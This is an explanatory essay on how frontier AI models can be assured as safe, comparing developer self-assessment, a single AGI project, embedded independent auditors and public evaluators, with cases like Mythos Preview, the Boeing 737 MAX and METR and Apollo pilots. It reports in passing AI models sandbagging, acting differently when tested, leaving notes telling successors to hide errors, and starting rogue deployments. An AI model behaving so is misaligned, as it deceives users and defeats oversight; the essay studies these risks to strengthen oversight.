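Liability also gives the developer a reason to be careful. If its model causes harm, the developer may face lawsuits and lose customers, whereas a testing firm may risk little more than its reputation. This incentive works less well for very large harms, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $100 billion releases a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $1 billion. If money is all that motivates it, the company will spend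 far too little on preventing the disaster. Victims must also prove what went wrong, often using the company's own records. A company that expects to hand those records to a court has some reason not to write down its doubts.

Secrecy is another reason to rely on the developer, because every outside team that receives a model without safeguards is one more place from which someone could steal or misuse it. The Forum wants assessors to show that they can protect sensitive material before they get any, and to receive only the minimum they need. It also says that few outside organisations can do work that is both rigorous and secure. This is a serious objection to giving an unsafeguarded model to a small testing group with ordinary office security. But secrecy often matters most in highly specialised or classified fields, where the Forum thinks outsiders may be especially helpful because developers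 may lack the data or expertise.

Newer models make the insiders' advantage larger and harder to check. Mythos Preview scored so well on many of Anthropic's most objective tests that they were no longer very informative. Anthropic relied instead on trends in performance and on its own staff's reports of the model's strengths and weaknesses, which it called "inherently subjective". Nobody outside had comparable experience with the model, but hope or a deadline can most easily affect judgements of this kind. Anthropic admitted that it had found oversights late in its evaluation, which had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities, and that it might not have found them all. Few companies volunteer such admissions, so this one is evidence of Anthropic's honesty, but it also strengthens the case for outside review.

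### One project instead of several

The case for a single project starts from competition. A company that delays a model for three months of safety work may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, but a single project would have no rivals. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research group Forethought, examines this argument and several related ones. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

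The argument from competition assumes that rivalry does more harm than good to safety, that regulation couldn't remove most of the harm while leaving several companies in place, and that the race wouldn't move elsewhere. Forethought doubts all three assumptions. Teams inside one project can race each other, and China might speed up in response to an American project. Rivals also have reasons to examine each other's systems, publish safety research and build safer products. But customers will reward a safer product only if they can tell which one it is, so this healthier kind of competition depends on already having good safety assurance.

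A variant of the argument is that if the United States pooled its computing power, it might get far enough ahead of China to slow down when the most dangerous systems arrived. This works only if pooling increases the lead and leaders are willing to use it to slow down. Forethought points out that politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China might find it harder to pause.

Supporters of a single project also argue that it would be easier to protect from theft, because it would have fewer security systems that can fail, more money to spend on them and closer access to government protection. They have to assume that the number of projects matters more than their size, since one very large project might have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller ones combined. They also have to assume that spies wouldn't try much harder to break into a project if it were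 the only one worth stealing from, and that the government couldn't protect several companies as well as one. Forethought thinks a single project would be harder to steal from but a more tempting target, and doesn't know which effect is larger.

Supporters can also argue from the number of chances for something to go wrong. Suppose each project has an independent 5 per cent chance of building a system that escapes human control, and one such system is enough for a catastrophe. With one project the risk is 5 per cent. With five it is:

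1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23 per cent

This argument is strong if the projects fail independently. If they use similar training methods and share blind spots, they may fail or succeed together, and the risk with five projects could be close to 5 per cent. A single project might also become more dangerous than any of the five would have been, because no comparable project would be watching it.

That last possibility leads to the main objection, the concentration of power. With no competing project, few outsiders would have both the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The project could keep its best systems for itself, and it would work more closely with the government than any of several companies would. Forethought thinks a single project could probably install secret loyalties more easily for the same reason. Rules could limit the project, but its managers and the government could later drop them,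 whereas a company can't remove the competition it faces from rivals.

This objection also depends on several projects staying independent of one another and of the government, because otherwise power will concentrate anyway. The risk of a coup or a permanent dictatorship must also be large compared with the risk of losing control of AI. Researchers at Forethought put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, which they say is lower than many people's estimate. Someone who puts it much higher could accept their analysis of power and still want a single project. The researchers conclude that centralising is probably bad on balance, but they are much more confident that nobody should feel sure either way.

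How a project is designed could matter more than how many projects there are. One of Forethought's suggestions is a project that does only the safety testing and the initial, most expensive stage of training, then shares its models with private companies that adapt and sell them. This would limit the project's commercial power, but everyone would still rely on one organisation's word about the underlying model, and a flaw or hidden loyalty from that first stage could reach every product. Forethought's later note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) considers how several countries might run a project together. Sharing control would at least give each government a reason to check what the others were doing.

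The weaker proposal, that one careful company should lead, requires outside evidence of which company is careful before anyone can choose a leader. Developers' descriptions of themselves aren't enough, since a careless company can also write a reassuring system card.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Anthropic put much of this reasoning into practice in April 2026, when it decided not to offer Mythos Preview to the public. Instead, it gave selected organisations access for defensive work through its Project Glasswing programme. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page lists launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model.

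Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview because the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and then exploit them by itself. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic's researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that they were most worried by its ability to combine separate weaknesses into a complete attack. In one test on Firefox flaws, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 produced two in several hundred attempts. Defenders with early access could repair their software before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have such a tool within 6 to 12 months. It also reported that the programme's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations.

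In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepted the restriction, while noting that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity. An Anthropic researcher had mentioned a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Willison found the recent repair in the public code and confirmed that the surrounding lines were that old. Outsiders could check less about many of the other findings, because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model directly and, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, judged it a significant leap but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended systems.

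The evidence for the danger was fairly good, so the restriction looks sensible. The best objection is that the company made the decision itself. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called it deeply concerning that companies, not regulators, were deciding how to handle such risks. Even Anthropic's own safety policy didn't require it to hold the model back, so different management could have released it without breaking a rule. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Claude Mythos*, pointed out that Anthropic could in theory have used the attacks itself, so the arrangement was safe partly because the company didn't want to use them.

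Limiting access to a few parties may still not prevent leaks. SingerLewak's *Anthropic’s Mythos Preview* (2026), a post on a professional-services firm's blog, mentions reported unauthorised access to the model involving an outside vendor that Anthropic hadn't named. If the report is right, it slightly supports both sides. An outsider was the weak point, as advocates of secrecy would expect, but the developer had chosen that outsider and the public learned few details.

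A developer's decision to withhold a model is also easier to trust than a decision to release one, because withholding it means giving up sales. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. On 9 June, it publicly released Fable 5, which had Mythos-level abilities behind safeguards. The safeguards may have been almost ready on 2 June, and government testers later thought well of them. But on 9 June, an ordinary customer had little evidence besides Anthropic's word of what had changed in a week.

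One company's restraint protects people much less once several companies have a similar model, and Anthropic's head start was always going to end. In late November 2026, Anthropic still limited its newest Mythos model to vetted organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. The same page listed a score for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber on one hacking benchmark that was about level with Mythos 5.1's, although the two companies' models were tested on different tasks.

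### Self-certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has a well-documented case of a manufacturer checking its own product. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, lets some Boeing employees act on its behalf. According to AirInsight, these "authorized representatives" have special permission to represent the FAA's interests when checking whether aircraft systems and designs meet its requirements. The reasons for allowing this resemble those for trusting AI developers, since Boeing's engineers know the aircraft and are there during its design.

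The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes later crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both accidents involved MCAS, flight-control software that could automatically push the nose down because of one faulty sensor.

People at Boeing had seen signs of trouble. According to Business Jet Traveler, an authorized representative raised concerns inside the company in 2016, including about repeated MCAS activation, but didn't pass them to the FAA. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to the MCAS software, and called the condition "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing withheld that result from the FAA, its customers and the pilots who flew the aircraft, according to a congressional investigation described in Plane & Pilot's *House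 Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*.

That investigation produced the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The report blamed bad technical assumptions, Boeing's lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which the committee thought had fallen under the industry's influence. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) adds that Boeing was under pressure to compete with the Airbus A320neo and cut costs to keep production on schedule. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, so a reader might discount some of its language. But the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General reached similar conclusions in drier terms in 2021. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process,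 but that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that the certification system didn't ensure that Boeing's representatives were independent enough.

Boeing had nearly everything that is supposed to make a developer a good judge of its own product. It knew the design, it could test and fix the aircraft, and it was liable for accidents. But its knowledge didn't reach people who could have acted on it. Still, the watchdog acknowledged that the FAA had historically had an excellent safety record, and manufacturers' employees had long done part of the agency's certification work. The crashes are a poor argument for ending all self-assessment, but a much better one against letting the manufacturer decide which of its findings the regulator sees.

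The comparison with AI is imperfect, mostly in ways that make developers' self-assurance look weaker. Boeing's staff used powers that the FAA had delegated to them and could take back. No American agency certifies AI models before release in the same way, so a developer's safety team usually has no regulator it must report to. Aviation also had a four-second standard, so 10 seconds was plainly a failure. The Frontier Model Forum says that tests for advanced AI capabilities lack technical standards, so if an AI company left out a bad result, people might not agree afterwards that it was bad. Investigators also look into aircraft crashes, but they may never look into a model that slightly biases thousands of policy memos.

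AI developers have a clear advantage in being able to correct a mistake quickly once they know about it, as long as they control the model. Anthropic took Fable 5 away from every user on the day the government ordered restrictions, while 737 MAX aircraft kept flying for more than four months between the two crashes. A developer loses this ability if it lets people download the model or if someone steals it.

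### When trusting the developer would be right

Developer self-assurance is reasonable where a mistake would do limited damage and the company could reverse it. The Forum similarly says that targeted checks of the developer's own work may be enough for models far from dangerous levels of ability. For a model near those levels, the developer's judgement could still deserve the most weight if evidence of problems could reliably reach people outside the company. An engineer who disagreed with a release would need to be able to take the evidence to someone the company's managers couldn't overrule. The company would also have to preserve test records unedited and carry enough insurance to make it care about harms larger than its own value. Excluding outsiders entirely makes sense only if the risk of leaks exceeds the value of what they would find.

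The case for a single project depends on further conditions. Rivalry between developers would have to be damaging safety in a way that regulation couldn't fix, and the project would have to be harder to steal from without provoking much stronger attacks or a faster Chinese programme. People outside the project would need the technical skill to inspect its models and the power to stop its work or replace its managers. They would need that power before the project built anything that could help those managers resist, because Forethought has seen no plan that would reliably restrain a project after that point.

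## The case for independent auditors with inside access

A developer's inside knowledge is more useful to the public if someone outside the company can check it. Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 that independent auditors do this at companies whose general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the best. Several of the proposal's almost 50 authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would gain work if companies adopted it but also know from experience what outside assessors lack.

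### Why publication is not enough

Some safety evidence has to stay secret, so the simpler remedy of making developers publish it all would not work. If a company explained exactly how its filters recognise a request for help with a nerve agent, it would help people write requests that get through. Training details are also valuable to competitors. Brundage and colleagues expect non-public evidence to become more important, partly because companies may keep their most dangerous systems for internal use or for selected customers. Outsiders would then learn little about the worst risks by testing the public product.

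A reader of published test scores can't tell whether the company ran the tests under favourable conditions, softened a bad result or left it out. An auditor with the original logs can choose which results to examine and ask the people who ran the tests what happened.

Brundage and colleagues still want companies to publish more than they do. Their argument shows that somebody has to read the confidential evidence on the public's behalf, but the public also needs a reason to believe that person. An auditor is more credible than the developer only if the auditor has less to gain from a favourable finding and can show readers enough of the evidence for it. How much the auditor stands to gain depends partly on who pays for the audit.

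### Why auditors should examine the whole company

An accurate audit of one model can still mislead people about the company that made it. Developers keep many models, including research versions and previews for partners. The public model may be the best behaved, while staff use a more capable one that has permission to change the company's code. A favourable report on the public model would then falsely reassure readers about the internal one.

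Audit results also go out of date. If the company gives the same model a new tool or loosens a filter, last month's audit no longer describes the product. A system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may carry it out when another program breaks the task into innocent-looking steps. And a company can protect its public service well but its model weights badly, and anyone who stole the weights could run the model without safeguards. Brundage and colleagues know of at least two leading developers that have already had research secrets stolen.

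Proponents of inside access want auditors to examine computing hardware and management as well as models. Hardware matters because training a large model takes so much computing power that an undisclosed project would leave part of a company's computing use unexplained. If a company can account for only 80 per cent of its use, auditors know to ask about the rest. Interviews and records of past decisions help auditors judge how far to trust the other information the company provides.

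The Hugging Face attack is good evidence for this wider view, since the trouble arose well before any release. Apollo Research adds that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself, including whether the company's monitors cover every use and how staff respond to worrying behaviour. An evaluator who receives only the model can't test these controls. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so records of their ordinary work inside the company can be more informative than more tests.

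### The four AI Assurance Levels

Auditors can reach a reassuring conclusion after three weeks' work or three years', so readers need to know how thoroughly they investigated. Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are meant to indicate this. The level describes how certain the conclusion is, so an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

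| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Time | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system through an online connection, with its written reasoning and with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; key staff | Most of what the company says | A few weeks to a few months | Possible now, after early pilots |
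| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the inner workings of the main systems; samples of training records; accounts of computing use; past incidents; staff from several departments | That the areas not sampled resemble those sampled, and that nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | Months at least | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | The full workings of every model; training data; continuous monitoring; any decision and all relevant staff | That the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several years | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
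| AAL-4, very high | All of this, with tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips themselves and surprise inspections | That nobody has a wholly new way to cheat or to break well-studied encryption | Continuous | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The proposal very roughly estimates that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

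Suppose a developer claims that a model it is about to sell cannot automate AI research, while its own researchers use a stronger, unreleased model with special tools. The company isn't hiding the stronger model, but the claim doesn't cover it. An auditor with inside access costs more, but could tell readers that the stronger model exists and that the claim doesn't apply to it.

At AAL-1, the auditors spend three weeks giving the public model research tasks, and it fails at the long ones. They report that they "found no evidence that this model can complete a research project without human help". They rely on the company's word that they had a suitable version of the model and the right tools, and they would probably miss a model that was doing badly on purpose.

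At AAL-2, auditors have months to repeat some of the company's own tests, look inside the model for signs that it is deliberately underperforming, and interview researchers about how they work. They report that the model on sale can't automate research, but that a stronger one already completes projects lasting several days in the two teams they examined. People in those teams still choose the questions and check the results. The AAL-1 report was correct, but a regulator who read only that report would have misjudged how close the company was to automating its research. The auditors still have to assume that other teams haven't automated more of their research.

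AAL-3 auditors don't need that assumption, because they can examine any team and follow every large training run as it happens. They can say that no model at the company has run research without human direction in the past year, and that they would expect to notice if one did. AAL-4 auditors could say the same even if the managers were trying hard to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues take that standard from arms control, where each side assumes the other may cheat, and think it might one day be needed to check an agreement between the United States and China.

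The big weakness is that auditors can't yet work at the levels designed to catch deception. In the laboratory experiment with a planted goal, the teams that succeeded had the model's weights and training data, which auditors get in full only at AAL-3 and above. An audit that companies can buy today could catch carelessness and honest mistakes, but would be much less likely to find a secret loyalty.

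### What auditors have done so far

At the end of 2025, most practice fell below even AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and that system cards sometimes didn't name the outsiders who had tested a model. The tests were one-off, focused on what models could do, and paid little attention to how companies made decisions. Brundage and colleagues count one exception, METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, among the first AAL-1 audits.

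METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, was more ambitious because it examined how four companies used AI internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. They also told METR how staff used and monitored AI and how fast progress was going. METR ran its own tests between 16 February and 16 March and combined the results with this information and published research. It then wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose before METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them very hard to detect or stop.

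METR acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Until a company approved the use of its information, it could withdraw without the public finding out. Readers therefore know that four companies finished, but not whether another withdrew after a bad result. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies, explaining that its work depends on good relationships with them. The exercise seems to fall between the two lowest levels on Brundage and colleagues' scale, because METR asked an AAL-2 question about whole companies but had only four weeks and relied heavily on what the companies told it.

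METR later studied one company in more depth. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR could interview researchers and see test scores for unreleased models, and it concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. That is close to the AAL-2 finding in the invented example.

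METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) partly disagrees with Anthropic. The reviewers had seen a private version of the risk report and a lot of other internal data. They agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review is good evidence that an assessor can depend on a company for access and still contradict it in public.

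Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk in the October assessment but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't check how METR reached those conclusions. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a "roadmap" and so worsen the risk that worried METR. This argument is reasonable, and it would apply to almost any evidence about dangerous progress. But METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so another expert might have read it differently, and nobody outside the two organisations can find out.

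As a partial remedy, Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a shortened report and giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. At AAL-3, a separate oversight body would also receive the full report and could inspect the audit itself. Review by such a body would increase public confidence more than adding a few paragraphs to the published version.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

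METR's October assessment was separate from Anthropic's September promise to bring evaluators into the company, which Anthropic began to carry out on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that a METR team has started to receive employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments. The stated aim is to close the gap between the company's understanding of its systems and the evaluators' understanding.

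Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models (how their parts fit together). Their access is broad, but it falls short of the full access of AAL-3 because it excludes the architecture.

Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and, like METR, can publish without approval. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. Faculty,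 Accenture's AI business, is to test models and try to break their safeguards. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face.

The tiers let Anthropic start working with an evaluator before trusting it with everything, but they also let Anthropic decide who moves up. An evaluator that wants to reach the highest tier has a reason to be agreeable while it is in the lowest, which is the tier where Anthropic can block a report's publication.

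### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November. The agreement with Apollo Research has the most detailed public terms. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months. They will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to make itself or its successors less aligned or less tightly controlled. They will study whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice it.

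Answering these questions requires access to training. OpenAI had already found that GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, began leaving notes that advised later versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A tester with access only to the finished model might never see such a note. Apollo will be able to examine the relevant code and data, the rewards and reasoning from training runs, and intermediate versions of models, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though it has promised not to do so merely because the material is unfavourable.

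The other three have different tasks:

- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Mowshowitz quotes terms under which METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI also has a preliminary agreement with METR for a second exercise, a test of the systems that monitor its models.
- Transluce will look for gaps and possible improvements in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.
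- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, and on that description it is closer to technical help than to an audit.

Apollo will publish two reports, which will include a list of the questions it couldn't answer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for redactions just because a finding is unwelcome. Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

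A stricter rule covers what employees say. Apollo can publish information based on their remarks only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI attests to it, or formally confirms it. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can report the gap if it finds it in the logs. If it finds no record and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions, but it can't publish the engineer's account. The rule reasonably protects OpenAI from gossip and honest misunderstandings, but it also makes some findings depend on the company's formal confirmation, which an AAL-2 auditor is supposed to need less.

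Critics object that none of this is the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reports. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because nobody had forced OpenAI to sign them, but he concluded that they don't meet Altman's commitment. He also noted that OpenAI linked them to the White House accord without mentioning the September pledge.

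OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The critics are right that the pledge falls short, since an employee doesn't need permission to talk to a colleague. Apollo can rely mainly on records to investigate whether training rewards subversion, and the access it has described looks strong for that. The limits on conversation matter more for learning what employees never wrote down, or wrote down but didn't pass on. At Boeing, an authorized representative raised concerns about MCAS inside the company, but they never reached the regulator. An assessor would have needed to meet that employee, who might not have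 been on a list that Boeing drew up.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outside auditors or evaluators assess whether the controls work. Internal teams are to deal with risks that emerge, and an independent committee of each company's board is to oversee the findings and the response.

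Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not specify who counts as a qualified assessor, what independence requires or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. She runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would probably benefit from stricter rules, but she is right about the omissions. The phrase "auditors or evaluators" is also so broad that one company could bring in a team for months to examine its practices while another paid for three weeks of tests on a single product's controls, and both could say they had met their commitment.

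NDTV Profit reported in September that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". The closest thing to an enforcer is a committee of the company's own board. A signatory that hired a friendly assessor, or none, would mainly risk embarrassment.

State authorities can still sue after something goes wrong. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records, but usually only after the harm has occurred. A law requiring audits in advance could give auditors the records sooner and punish a company that refused to provide them.

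Even a legal duty may achieve little if legislators define it badly. In 2021 New York City passed a law requiring audits of AI tools used in hiring. According to *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, by the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

### Too few auditors, box-ticking and neglected harms

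In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said of METR's team at Anthropic, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared its evaluators to bank examiners, and Krell replied that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners and have decades of experience with the process. He also argued that six people with employee-level access will receive the same large volume of documents as an employee and spend most of their time keeping up.

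A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a company has 1,000 incident records, ten of which reveal a serious problem, and the auditors have time to read 50 chosen at random. Each of the ten has a 95 per cent chance of going unread, so the chance that the auditors miss them all is about:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60 per cent

If the auditors could read 300 records, the chance would fall to about 3 per cent. Both figures assume that the company has handed over every record and that the auditors recognise a serious problem when they see one.

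Instead of choosing records at random, auditors can begin with those most likely to matter, ask staff where to look, or have AI agents sort the documents, with some loss of judgement. A small team can also limit the number of questions it takes on. Apollo's six people have 24 staff-months for four questions, or six staff-months for each. That may be enough for useful answers about particular models, but it wouldn't be enough to vouch for OpenAI as a whole.

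Krell himself would rather have the METR team than not, and he wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable. Brundage and colleagues similarly expect a lead auditor to bring in specialists in fields such as security and biology. They would also create an accreditation programme so that the profession can grow quickly without admitting unqualified people. Skilled people will probably be harder to find than money, since even several million dollars a year is little for a leading developer.

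A larger profession could make box-ticking worse, because new auditors with little experience will want a checklist. Brundage and colleagues list box-ticking among the most urgent dangers to their proposal. Financial auditing has struggled with it for decades. Financial auditors also face a public that believes an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, when they promise much less. An AI company that knows the checklist can also prepare for it, in which case passing the audit mainly shows that the company prepared.

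They would let auditors choose their own measures and change course when something looks odd. Their model is penetration testing, where a company hires people to break into its systems by any route they can find. They also want a public-interest body to oversee the auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. This approach seems broadly right, but two auditors who choose different methods may reach results that nobody can compare, and companies will want to know in advance what they must do to pass. A fixed core of tests, with time reserved for open-ended investigation, would be a sensible compromise. Until an oversight body exists, customers have to judge each auditor for themselves.

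CDT, by contrast, worries that assessors may neglect the harms that affect people most. The embedded projects at OpenAI and Anthropic support this concern so far, since they deal mainly with misaligned models, dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. None of the published plans gives much attention to unfair treatment by automated systems or to users who become emotionally dependent on chatbots.

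The Brundage proposal is broader than these projects. Its four categories of risk are misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and a category that covers emotional dependence on AI, psychosis and self-harm. The researchers found that two laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, leave out that last category. The proposal deliberately excludes slower changes to society, such as people losing skills because they let AI do their thinking. That exclusion is defensible because working inside a company doesn't help an auditor see what is happening to skills elsewhere. A developer's usage data, however, may be the best evidence of how many people are emotionally dependent on AI. Auditors could study such data, with protections for users' privacy, if companies agreed to include it in the audit.

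CDT also warns that badly designed assessments could do more to protect AI companies than people. Brundage and colleagues see some of this protection as a benefit, because a company or its customers could use a good audit in court as evidence that they had taken reasonable care. That is fair if the audit covered what went wrong. But if a company showed a jury a favourable AAL-1 report on one model after a different, internal model had caused the harm, the report would protect the company even though the auditors had never assessed the model responsible. A court could guard against this by checking what the audit covered before considering its conclusion.

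## The case for public authorities as evaluators

Private auditors need the consent of the developers they evaluate. METR and Apollo Research work inside Anthropic and OpenAI on terms those companies accepted, and a developer can refuse an audit or end one. Advocates of public evaluation therefore argue that only a state has the mandate, classified knowledge and legal power to check an unwilling developer.

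### What a state can do that an auditor can't

The mandate matters because a safety assessment ends in a judgement about how much risk other people should bear. Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer in April 2026 that no developer should make that judgement about its own model. Bringing in a private auditor such as METR improves the evidence, but the auditor is also unelected, so this doesn't settle who has the right to decide. A government body answers to politicians whom voters can remove. A November 2026 Associated Press story, published in La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, compared AI with cars. American government researchers crash-test cars, share the results with the public and set national safety standards, but no agency does the equivalent for AI models.

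Classified knowledge matters for a narrower set of claims. To judge whether a model's answer about a nerve agent is dangerous, a tester has to know which steps most people fail at when they try to make one, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. Intelligence agencies also know more than a testing firm does about what foreign hackers can already do without AI. Governments lack this advantage for a claim such as "this model cannot automate AI research", because companies hold the relevant secrets. And if the reasons for a verdict are classified, the public has to take the government's word for it, much as it would otherwise have to take the developer's.

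Legal power is the hardest of the three for a private body to copy. A state can demand a model, order a company to delay a release and punish it for refusing. Even Anthropic, when it took Fable 5 offline in June, said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*. But a state could keep this power and license private verifiers to do the technical work, so the need for legal power doesn't by itself show that officials should run the tests.

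### Three public evaluators

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities and tries to break their safeguards. Its American counterpart began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The European Commission's AI Office is mainly a regulator. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained full enforcement powers over general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. It can now demand access to models and make developers reduce the risks of their most advanced ones, according to Pisonero Hernández in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

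| | UK AISI | US CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers | Tests by agreement with developers | Tests by agreement; other officials hold the power to restrict models | Can demand access and order developers to reduce risks |
| Staff | More than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 | A "tiny" division with no permanent director | Understaffed, in the view of some of its own officials |
| Budget | About $80 million a year, judging by the American figure | $10 million a year | Part of the Commission's spending |
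| Access | Unreleased models from several developers; Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, but reportedly not Mythos 5.1 | Long-standing relations with OpenAI, Anthropic and others | No access to Mythos by early May 2026 |
| Independence | A government body that regularly publishes its findings | A Commerce Department unit under growing White House control | Inside the Commission, which also enforces the rules |

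The British budget is an estimate based on the Associated Press's statement that CAISSI receives about one-eighth as much as its UK counterpart. Brundage and colleagues priced an AAL-2 audit at $1 million or more, so CAISSI's entire budget would pay for ten at most, leaving nothing for its own research.

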